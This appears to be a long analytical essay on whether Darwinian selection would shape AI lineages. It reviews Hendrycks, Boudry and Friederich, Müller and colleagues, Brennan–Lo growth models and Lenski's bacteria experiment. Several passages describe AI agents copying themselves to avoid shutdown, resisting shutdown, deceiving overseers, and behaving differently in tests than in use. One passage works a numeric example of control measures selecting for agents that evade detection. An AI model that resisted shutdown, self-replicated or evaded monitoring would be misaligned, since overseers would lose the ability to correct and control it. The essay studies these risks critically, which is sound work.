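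Copies also change as they gain experience. To keep their values from drifting apart, Shulman proposes that members consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that this would greatly slow innovation. Copies assigned to different jobs adapt to them, and what they have learned may be hard to merge into one mind. He also notes that winning groups in nature and business share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one. Most of the gains Shulman describes could come from contracts instead, because a copy could agree to the terms of its life, including its end, before it was created.

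Hanson's objection is weaker for agents that store what they learn in text files, because text files are easier to combine than brains. People already routinely start a new instance of a model for one task and end it afterwards, which somewhat resembles Shulman's scheme. But some agents, like the one Pan and colleagues describe, copy themselves when they learn of a planned shutdown.

### Risks that strike the whole lineage

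So far, fitness has meant an average number of descendants. That average poorly predicts which lineage prevails if good and bad conditions affect all members of a lineage at once, as can happen to AI copies that share weights or hardware.

In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) study the simplest version of this problem. Each individual chooses between two actions, and its number of offspring depends on its action and the state of the environment, which is the same for everyone. Offspring inherit their parent's probability of choosing each action.

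Suppose good and bad times are equally likely. A risky action leaves 3 offspring in good times and 0.2 in bad times, while a safe action always leaves 1. The risky action averages 1.6 offspring, so an individual trying to have as many descendants as possible on average would choose it. But a lineage that always takes the risk triples in a good generation and shrinks to a fifth of its size in a bad one. After one of each, it is at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size, so it will eventually die out.

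If a share $f$ of the lineage takes the risk and the rest play safe, the lineage multiplies by $1 + 2f$ in good times and by $1 - 0.8f$ in bad times. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

$$G(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 2f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8f)$$

The rate is highest where the derivative is zero, which gives $2/(1+2f) = 0.8/(1-0.8f)$, or $f = 0.375$. The best lineage therefore plays safe 62.5% of the time. It multiplies by 1.75 in good generations and 0.7 in bad ones, so in the long run it grows by a factor of about 1.11 per generation.

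| Share playing safe | Average offspring | Long-run growth per generation | Size after ten good and ten bad generations, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | −23% | 6 |
| 62.5% | 1.225 | +11% | about 7,600 |
| 100% | 1 | 0% | 1,000 |

The all-risky lineage has the highest average because of a few very lucky histories. To avoid shrinking, it needs at least 12 good generations out of 20, which happens about a quarter of the time. Over 100 generations, it needs at least 60 good ones, and the chance falls below 3%.

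A lineage that will eventually die out can outnumber its competitors for many generations. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) simulates animals that nest either in a valley, where they have three offspring if it is sunny and none if it rains, or on a plateau, where the outcomes are reversed. It is sunny 75% of the time. Starting from ten animals, the type that always chose the valley numbered nearly 16 million after 13 generations, while the type that chose it 75% of the time numbered only about 31,000. The first rain then wiped out the valley type, and the mixed type reached 174 million by generation 25. Anyone who judged AI lineages by a short run of good conditions could likewise mistake a lineage that will die out for the most successful one.

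The outcome is different if each individual's luck is independent of the others'. About half the members of a large lineage would then do well in any generation, and a lineage whose members all took the risk would reliably grow by 60% each generation. So selection may favour risk-taking among agents spread over unrelated machines and caution among agents that depend on a single supplier, even when each agent faces the same gamble.

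*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the Brennan–Lo model to AI lineages. The inherited trait is the share of copies that takes each action in a given situation. Lo and Zhao use the same growth result in their model of humans and AI, and they point out that mixing helps only if the copies don't all act alike. Suppose all the copies make the same choice in each generation, taking the risk with a probability of 37.5% and otherwise playing safe. In the example above, the lineage would then shrink by about 9% per generation, and always playing safe would be best. Copies that respond identically to the same news would need some source of randomness, or a division of labour, to benefit from mixing.

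When AI systems design their own successors, a system with few immediate offspring may still design excellent descendants. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the system with the highest "lineage exponent" wins in the long run. This exponent is the geometric mean, over very many generations, of the average fitness of the system's descendants in each generation. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise over time and may fall towards zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy of itself, fitness converges to the highest value it can reach.

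These results support a limited form of lineage maximisation. In Brennan and Lo's model, the type that takes over behaves exactly as if it aimed to maximise long-run growth. But its members don't calculate anything, and Brennan and Lo note that their results don't even require a nervous system. The behaviour is also optimal for growth only under the odds in which it evolved.

### Planning instead of selection

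An agent that can plan doesn't need an evolutionary history to promote its lineage. If someone gives a capable agent the goal of spreading its own kind, it can work out the growth formula and act on it immediately. An agent with a different goal may still protect itself, because it can't achieve that goal once someone switches it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems may for this reason develop incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Lo and Zhao cite both his argument and that of Dan Hendrycks, who examined how competition between AI developers can favour these tendencies.

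An evolved lineage and a planning one may behave identically in a stable environment, but they differ when conditions change. Suppose the chance of bad times in the earlier example rises from 50% to 75%. The evolved lineage keeps taking the risk 37.5% of the time and now shrinks by about 12% per generation, until a more cautious variant arises and displaces it. An agent deliberately promoting its lineage would notice the new odds and tell every copy to play safe, which would keep the lineage at a constant size.

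An agent might preserve itself only to achieve some other goal, such as finishing a mathematical proof. It will resist shutdown as long as nobody else is likely to finish the proof. If a better system from an unrelated lineage takes over the work, the agent has no further reason to survive and may hand over its computing power. It also has no reason to make copies of itself that would only slow the work down. An agent's resistance to shutdown therefore doesn't show that it cares about its descendants.

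Researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research have made a similar point about training, which also selects for behaviour and so can't distinguish between motives that produce the same actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers the actions that a pattern of thinking inside a model would lead to, and estimates how far those actions help the pattern to influence the AI's behaviour once the AI is in use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motive that can do equally well by this measure. Fitness-seekers want that influence itself, or something that leads almost directly to it. Schemers want something that the influence would let them achieve. "Kludges" are bundles of other motives that happen to produce the right behaviour together.

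The motives may matter a great deal later. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use. It also says that the model leaves out reflection. This omission is serious for lineages of capable agents, because an agent that thought about its evolved habit of copying itself might decide that the habit served none of its goals and give it up, much as people use contraception.

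Testers could look for the difference by putting agents in situations where an old habit no longer works. Okasha describes the case of *Portia* spiders, which stalk their prey by taking long detours around obstacles and seem to study the ground before they set off. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule based on whether they can see horizontal lines, rather than planning the route. In ordinary surroundings, the rule leads them to the prey.

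Tooby and Cosmides argue that even planning relies on categories shaped by past selection, so the distinction between planning and inherited habit is less sharp in practice. Selection may also favour planning itself if conditions change too quickly for inherited habits to keep up. But a planner needn't aim for its own lineage's success, since aiming to please customers may spread its copies just as well.

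A planner that did care about its lineage would also have to decide who belonged to it. Selection requires no such decision, because whatever is copied accumulates anyway. Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a descendant very broadly, as any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to produce similar things in turn. This includes novels inspired by an earlier novel and people who pick up a habit from others. On this view, advanced AI would be humanity's descendant because it inherits human culture. An AI agent that reasoned the same way might count a model trained on its outputs as a descendant, even if the two shared no weights.

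Several of Hanson's readers replied that defining descendants broadly gives nobody a reason to care about them. They argued that people love particular children, or humanity as a whole, and don't value descendants merely for being descendants. The same objection applies to AI agents, which would favour a distant successor only if their goals happened to cover it. The theory of selection doesn't predict how widely such goals would extend.

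Hanson also believes that evolved things tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and to be wary of coexisting rivals, even similar ones. If he is right, people have some reason to be generous to AI. It is less clear how AI lineages would treat people, because people would be their ancestors but also their rivals wherever both needed the same energy or land.

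## Would natural selection favour AI that harms humans?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes the best-known argument that natural selection would favour AI that harms humans. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that people can predict some basic traits of future AI without knowing how engineers will build it, just as astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity.

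### Competition and selfishness

Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Companies and armies compete, so they adopt the agents that work best and let them make more and more decisions. At first, people check the agents' work closely. After months without a mistake, they stop, because checking is slow and expensive, and organisations that keep doing it fall behind. Developers still build the agents, but competition increasingly determines which designs spread.

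The second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon disappear. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps to spread an agent's own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. A careful developer couldn't prevent this alone, because less scrupulous agents would outcompete its well-behaved ones.

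Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when this is safe and profitable. Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to do better in general. He also expects selection to favour agents that are hard to switch off. A company is more likely to drop an agent it could easily do without than one it relies on for its daily operations.

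Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also covers much milder behaviour. An AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless will often count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, applies the word even to AI that helps people build more intelligent successors if these are harder to interpret. In this broad sense, successful AI is almost certain to be selfish, since many customers pay for it because it replaces labour. But it doesn't follow that it will deceive its owners or resist shutdown, the traits that would make it dangerous. The argument needs separate evidence that selection favours those traits.

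Hendrycks offers the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could inspect its reasons in the same way. Language models then turned out to have abilities that their developers hadn't planned or foreseen. At each step, developers accepted less insight into a system in exchange for better performance, but that isn't evidence that the better system is more hostile.

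He also suggests that competition could eventually remove every value except fitness. If AI systems can edit their own values, those that care about anything else will spend resources on it and lose to those that don't. The survivors would be deliberate lineage maximisers. But this holds only if competition is so close that pursuing any other aim means losing. A system with a large lead could spend a tenth of its resources on mathematics, or on people, and stay ahead.

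### Altruism towards humans

Altruism has evolved many times in nature, so Hendrycks has to explain why it wouldn't evolve in AI. It can evolve through reciprocity, when an animal helps another that may return the favour, or helps to gain a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity would protect people only while they have something to offer. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and AI far more capable than any human might likewise gain little from cooperating with us.

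Kin selection is less likely to protect humans. Humans don't carry an AI lineage's inherited traits, so their relatedness to it is roughly zero, and Hamilton's condition $rb > c$ can't hold at any positive cost. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) AI systems would share much more with one another, so kin selection would tend to make them favour their own kind. Group selection might do the same. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops, and a group of AI systems would keep human members only if those humans made the group more successful.

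More intelligent AI might also reason its way to better morals, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AI acts on them. Any of these assumptions could fail. For example, an AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might conclude that energy should go to digital minds because they would produce more pleasure with it than people do.

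These are good objections, but they concern biological altruism, in which the helper gives up some of its own fitness. An AI doesn't have to give up any fitness to help people if they respond by making more copies of it. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this point in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He complained that Hendrycks, whom he describes as putting the probability of doom above 80%, had offered no mathematical model, although such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics.

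Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least for a while, and few people want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can motivate AI with contracts that tie its reward to its results, as they do with human workers. In economic theory, such a contract can produce the best possible outcome if the worker doesn't mind risk, but a worker who dislikes risk will do somewhat less than the ideal amount of work. People would stop investing in an AI that did no work.

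Both assumptions depend on people being able to tell what they are getting. Suppose an agent that exaggerates its achievements is copied 1.1 times for every copy of an honest agent, but in each generation its owners have a chance $p$ of catching it and deleting it before it spreads. On average, it leaves $1.1(1-p)$ copies for every honest one, so selection favours exaggeration if $p$ is below about 9% and honesty if it is above. Evolutionary theory provides this formula, but $p$ would have to be measured by testing real agents. Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI evolving together now provides some of the mathematics that Cowen asked for.

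### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this makes selfishness likely. Their reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, is based on Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places populations on several scales instead of dividing them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. The scales include how faithfully traits are copied, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are only marginal cases of evolution by natural selection, because they copy themselves without mutating.

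Boudry and Friederich expect AI to differ greatly from typical cases of evolution in several ways. Developers borrow from each other, so lines of descent mix. They may also redesign a system in one large step, with some idea of what the change will do. But a population that evolves in an unusual way can still be harmful. Bacteria often acquire resistance to antibiotics by copying genes from different lineages, as Rob Brooks points out in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. An AI agent might similarly work out what it needs in order to spread, and then find the code for it.

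For Boudry and Friederich, what matters most is how far intelligent agents direct evolution, above all by choosing what gets copied. They define domestication as control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Many dog breeds are fully domesticated, and people have bred them to be gentle and obedient. People often kill dogs that attack humans or keep them from breeding. Dog breeding involves variation, heredity and differences in fitness, but the result is close to the opposite of selfishness.

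Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI will undergo selection. He then predicts the traits that usually come from blind selection, where nobody chooses. In an appendix, he sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but say that it greatly affects which traits evolve. They are right about this, and the dispute does concern evolutionary theory. Even if AI will undergo selection, Hendrycks can't conclude that it will be selfish without showing which traits the selectors reward.

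The engineer Eric Drexler argues that machine learning doesn't reward systems for surviving or reproducing the way natural selection rewards animals. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance on tasks, and developers then keep the models and methods that perform well. This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct by default, but it doesn't rule out habits that happen to help a system persist. If training rewards an agent for finishing long tasks despite obstacles, the agent may come to treat a shutdown as an obstacle too.

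Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe either, because its safety depends on what its breeders want. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs, and they say that an army that bred AI for lethality would have domesticated it in their sense.

But fierce competition may keep breeders from getting what they want. Boudry and Friederich answer this worry with examples from other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents are expensive. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy produced.

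These examples show that competition need not erode safety, but in aviation a crash harms the customers themselves. A company whose AI agent quietly breaks the law may profit while strangers are harmed. Hendrycks compares this to a successful firm that pollutes. Whether AI resembles aviation or pollution will depend on liability law, regulation and how easily people can trace harm to its source. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that AI may be harder to regulate because it has many more uses than a reactor and engineers understand its inner workings much less well.

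They agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", meaning systems that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources. Selection among such systems could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. But they doubt that very intelligent AI would let this happen to itself, since it could plan its own evolution. That may be true of a single AI, or of several that cooperate. But if many rivals each planned their own improvements, nobody would be planning the competition between them, and selection could still favour the most aggressive.

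### The evolvable AI paper

*Evolvable AI*, by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. It argues that AI capable of genuine Darwinian evolution may emerge soon, and that this could matter more than the arrival of AI that matches human intelligence. It calls human-level intelligence an arbitrary threshold, in a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of breeding physical robots, similarly argues that robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if many of them cooperated.

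Müller and colleagues expect evolution to produce selfish actors whose behaviour departs from human goals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, an AI system that copies itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, even without any hostility. Müller and colleagues also draw on computer simulations in which nobody set the selection criteria. In Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, parasites, deception and arms races evolved.

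They also predict that evolving AI would learn to evade control. Unless control is perfect, it selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10 agents in a feral population of 10,000 have an inherited trick for avoiding detection. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary agents but only half of those with the trick. This leaves about 100 ordinary agents and 5 evasive ones, whose share has risen from 0.1% to nearly 5%. If the population grows back and the defenders repeat the clean-up, about 71% of the survivors will have the trick.

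This is sound evolutionary reasoning, but it relies on two conditions. The agents must have survived because of a heritable trait, not because a defender happened to overlook their server. They must also have time to multiply again. If the defenders in the example repeated the clean-up before the population grew back, only three or four agents would remain. Imperfect control can therefore still eliminate a lineage if it removes agents faster than they multiply.

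Müller and colleagues mainly recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under central human control, which they say must be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh propose controlling replication, controlling heredity and reshaping selection. To control heredity, people would treat fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters as genetic material, much as they might track a dangerous virus strain. *Robot Evolution* had already proposed something similar for machines with bodies, which would reproduce only in a central facility that people could shut down.

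A facility that builds robots is much easier to guard than a file of model weights. Developers have already published the weights of many capable models, and nobody can recall every copy. Absolute control of reproduction would therefore require controlling the computers that run the models, or it would have to apply only to future systems. It would also end most open publication of new weights.

### Many breeders

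Müller and colleagues find Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication too reassuring because it assumes central control. They argue that anyone can copy and alter an open model, and that many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and finally in a commentary in PNAS itself.

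Boudry argues that domestication has normally involved many breeders. Medieval crops and dogs were shaped by thousands of people making their own choices without a central programme, often without thinking about breeding. He argues that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will become selfish, just as dogs developed into many different breeds. This argument is persuasive for traits that only some breeders want, but weaker for traits that help under almost any criterion. Looking good in tests is one such trait, because all breeders will select for it if they each keep the agents that appear to perform best.

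Müller and colleagues also note that a company may select its AI for obedience, while a platform that later uses the AI selects for holding people's attention or getting past filters. Boudry agrees that this could cause harm and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He attributes the harm to people pursuing profit, so he sees no reason to call the AI selfish. The two sides disagree here over whether to describe a harmful product in terms of what benefits its maker or what helps it get copied, and hardly at all about evolution or AI.

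### Breeding for intelligence

People bred cattle for milk and maize for larger ears, and neither trait made them harder to control. But AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Müller and colleagues think this could make even the breeder scenario go wrong.

Boudry responds that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades, and although these now easily beat the best human players, they are no harder to control. He says a wish to dominate has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't come automatically with greater ability.

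He may be right about the wish to escape, but the chess example is weak evidence about the ability, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. The agents in the replication tests could operate computers, and the newer commercial models were much better than the older ones at breaking into a server and installing a model there. General intelligence therefore does seem to increase the ability to escape. The motive could come instead from a user with bad intentions or an instruction passed from copy to copy. This disagreement is about AI rather than evolution, and researchers can investigate it by testing whether more capable models are harder to stop.

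### Deception without a reproductive stake

Hendrycks worries that AI will learn to hide its selfishness from the people who select it. He compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. He adds that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when others are watching.

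Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular. An AI that hides its selfish aims to avoid being weeded out must already have selfish aims, which the argument was supposed to explain. For deception to count as a product of evolution, they say, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their developers noticing and selecting against it.

The circularity is easier to avoid than critics suggest, because the initial variation that selection needs doesn't have to be selfishness. A model might behave better in tests simply because they resemble its training. If developers keep the models that do best in tests, they may select for a difference between tested and untested behaviour, even though no model has any interest in its own survival. Volkswagen's diesel cars showed a similar difference, polluting less in emissions tests than on the road. This doesn't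 explain why a model's untested behaviour would include a drive for power.

Boudry also doubts that current language models deceive people in any deep sense. He says they have learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a human character would deceive. He thinks deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because developers retrain models that show it. In Price equation terms, the developers are acting on both selection and transmission.

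Müller and colleagues reply that it makes little difference whether deception evolved or came from training, because either way it gives an AI agent leverage over people. The agent could use this leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences. Deception would then lead to evolution in the open instead of resulting from it.

They are right that an agent can do harm without a reproductive stake, but this weakens the specifically evolutionary part of their case. If training alone can produce dangerous deception, people should worry about it whether or not AI ever forms lineages. The evolutionary argument adds a reason to expect deception to persist and spread once it exists. Whether it does depends on how often people detect it, and on whether retraining removes it or teaches the model to hide it better. Developers can measure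 detection rates with planted examples, but it is much harder to establish from behaviour alone whether retraining has removed the deception.

### Judging by outward behaviour

This difficulty is part of a more general one. In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that people will inevitably evaluate complex evolving AI by its phenotype, the biologists' term for an organism's observable traits as opposed to the genes behind them. They say this makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find.

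Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 tasks. If testers run 10,000 tasks, they have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then run a million tasks a day, they can expect about ten such failures daily, even if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

Boudry and Friederich note that breeders domesticated plants and animals long before anyone knew about DNA, and that some of their potatoes turned out to be poisonous. They conclude that selecting without understanding is risky but doesn't produce selfishness the way blind selection does. That answers Hendrycks better than it answers Müller and colleagues, whose point is about rare disasters and doesn't require selfishness. Scale also matters, because a bad potato variety could poison only the people who ate it, whereas a company can put the same faulty model into millions of uses at once.

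The severity of the problem depends largely on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers could reliably recognise dangerous plans in a model's internal workings, they would no longer have to rely on its behaviour alone.

### Feral descendants of tame ancestors

AI bred for obedience might stay fairly obedient after escaping human control, by analogy with feral dogs. A reader of Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

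Whether a tame trait lasted would depend on how much it hindered an agent from copying itself. Politeness might last a long time, because it hardly affects copying. Refusing to break into computers would be a serious handicap, as Qwen's many refusals in the break-in tests suggest, and anyone with the weights can remove that tendency by fine-tuning, without waiting for mutations. The comparison with dogs is therefore reassuring mainly for the first generations and for traits that don't limit copying.

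Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a true catastrophe. Well-behaved AI would help hunt feral AI. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The record of computer viruses is weak evidence about replicators that mutate, because most viruses don't. Boudry and Friederich class most of them as marginal cases of evolution for this reason. The comparison with parasites fits only while feral AI depends on machines that people maintain. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, but a competitor for the same land or energy can survive without its rivals. Boudry acknowledges that early humans exterminated several species of large animals. He regards this as an exception because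 those animals were not intelligent, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated systems being at least as capable as the feral ones and staying loyal.

### How near is the danger?

Müller and colleagues say that some current methods of AI development are "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents become parents, and that no agent reproduces on its own. He is right about the published design. But the system does show that agents can generate useful inherited variation by themselves. To turn it into an ecosystem, someone would have to remove the tests and let the agents find their own computers.

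In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite the experiments in which agents copied themselves. These experiments show that the danger is closer than Boudry's picture of total domestication suggests, although they didn't demonstrate selection between competing lines of copies.

Müller and colleagues drew a comparison with COVID-19 when they warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry answered that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved for a very long time in bats and other animals, while AI has evolved only under human control. Müller and colleagues agree about the virus but say that he misread the comparison. They meant that experts knew before the pandemic how new diseases pass from animals to people, and that stricter rules could have blocked those routes. Boudry's point is still a good reason to doubt that the first escaped AI would be highly adapted to surviving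 outside human control. However, an AI agent, unlike a virus, can plan, so it might work out within hours what a virus needs many generations to acquire.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that if some experts think human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks has reached intuitions similar to theirs, but agreement among people who use the same evolutionary reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning is right.

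Neither biology nor computer science can settle how cautious to be. The Rio wording refers to cost-effective measures, so the cost of a safeguard still matters. A ban on AI that copies itself without supervision would cost little, and Boudry supports one. Central control over every copy of every AI system would cost far more, because universities and small companies depend on models they can download and alter. To justify that cost, supporters of central control would need some estimate of how likely feral AI is and how much such control would reduce the risk.

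## How well has evolution been predicted where it could be observed?

Biologists have watched bacteria evolve for decades, and computer scientists have done the same with programs. Researchers have been good at predicting how quickly a population improves in a constant environment, but they have seldom foreseen which new traits would appear or which loopholes a population would find in the experimenter's selection criterion.

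### Twelve populations of bacteria

In February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from two ancestors that differed only in a harmless marker. Every day, someone in his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria divide until they run out of glucose. Lenski set the food and the schedule, but he doesn't select which bacteria survive. The populations go through almost seven generations a day, and by 2021 they had passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

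Lenski described his original expectations to the ecologist Jeremy Fox in *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015). He expected the bacteria to improve more and more slowly, with the early gains coming in steps as one beneficial mutation after another took over a population. Both predictions came true. He says he had not imagined the more interesting outcomes.

The twelve populations changed in similar ways. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reports that a typical population was about 70% fitter than its ancestor after 50,000 generations, and that two populations typically differed in fitness by only a few percent. In populations with ordinary mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the genes. However, two populations rarely had exactly the same mutation. After studying a few populations, a biologist could have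 guessed which genes would change in the others, but not the exact mutations. Nobody could have listed those genes in 1988, when no one had yet sequenced a bacterial genome.

The experiment also produced a successful long-range forecast. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that biologists might once have predicted that the bacteria would reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. Lenski and colleagues compared a curve that levels off in this way with a power law, which slows down but never stops:

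$$w(t) = (1 + bt)^a$$

Here $w$ is fitness relative to the ancestor after $t$ generations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the data. With $a = 0.095$ and $b = 0.005$, for example, the bacteria would be 26% fitter after 2,000 generations, 69% fitter after 50,000 and 110% fitter after 500,000. The power law fitted the measurements better. When the researchers fitted it to only the earlier measurements, it accurately predicted fitness much later in the experiment.

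This forecast needed early data from the same populations in an unchanging environment and covered only the rate of improvement. Even steady improvement isn't guaranteed. Lenski describes a yeast experiment in which fitness declined over the long term, even though selection favoured every replacement. Type B displaced type A, and type C displaced B, but A could beat C.

Identical flasks also produced some very different populations. Half of the twelve evolved unusually high mutation rates, and several of these later evolved lower rates. One population split into two lineages that have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations. One is better at using glucose, and the other at using the acetate that the bacteria release as waste.

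### Citrate and the tape of life

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so. The other eleven still haven't, even though each has had billions of mutations. The ability is hard to evolve partly because a cell has to rearrange its DNA to switch on the gene that lets citrate in, and partly because the cell grows well on citrate only if it already has certain other mutations.

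Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's laboratory, tested whether the evolution of citrate use had depended on the population's history. He revived frozen bacteria from different points in its past and let thousands of new populations evolve from them. Later bacteria produced citrate users more often than early ones, which suggests that earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve. If a single chance mutation could have produced citrate users at any time, early and late bacteria should have produced them equally often.

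This result bears on an old dispute about how far chance shapes evolution. According to *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that life would turn out totally different if it started again from 600 million years ago, and he compared mass extinctions to lotteries. Another palaeontologist, Conway Morris (2010), argues in *Evolution* that life has surprisingly few workable options and so keeps arriving at the same ones. For example, flight evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among theropods, the group of dinosaurs that gave rise to birds.

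Conway Morris doesn't think the citrate result refutes him. Most other microbes can use citrate, and in nature *E. coli* sometimes gets the ability from plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. He therefore calls the role of chance in Lenski's experiment "genuine, but of only parochial relevance".

Gould and Conway Morris could both be right, because they were making different forecasts. Biologists could have confidently predicted that some microbe would evolve to feed on citrate, but not that a particular population would do so within thirty years. Someone worried about one population needs a forecast for that population, and examples of convergence elsewhere don't show when it will evolve a trait or how likely it is to do so.

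Some of the confusion comes from two meanings of "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* explains that a contingent event can be one that is unlikely, or one that depends on an earlier event and becomes quite likely once that has happened. Blount's replays showed that the change depended on earlier mutations, though even bacteria from later generations seldom made it. If biologists had known which preparatory mutations to look for, they could have identified the population most likely to change in advance.

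How hard it was to evolve citrate use also depended on the conditions. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) question how much the result shows about contingency. Their group had earlier evolved bacteria that could use citrate within about 100 generations by selecting for that ability directly. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that a lineage had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition subsided.

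The bacteria that couldn't use citrate initially survived on glucose and on carbon compounds released by the citrate users, according to *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015). The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the type that couldn't use citrate went extinct. Long coexistence is therefore weak evidence that a less capable lineage will last.

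### Programs that copy themselves

Digital organisms evolve faster than bacteria, and researchers can record every ancestor. In Avida, each organism is a short computer program that copies itself with occasional errors. Programs that perform certain logical operations receive more processing time, so they copy themselves faster.

In 2003, Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex features originate. They rewarded nine operations and gave the largest reward for the hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit. That operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where it was the only one rewarded. This confirmed Darwin's expectation that complex features build on simpler ones that were already useful. But the successful populations took different routes, and theory didn't predict which route each would take. Some of the essential mutations were harmful when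 they first appeared.

In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved a population of 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy a string of 100 bits that encoded its own design. Its success with the digits determined how many offspring it could expect. Mutations came from the networks' own copying mistakes, whereas in Avida the designers set the rate of copying errors.

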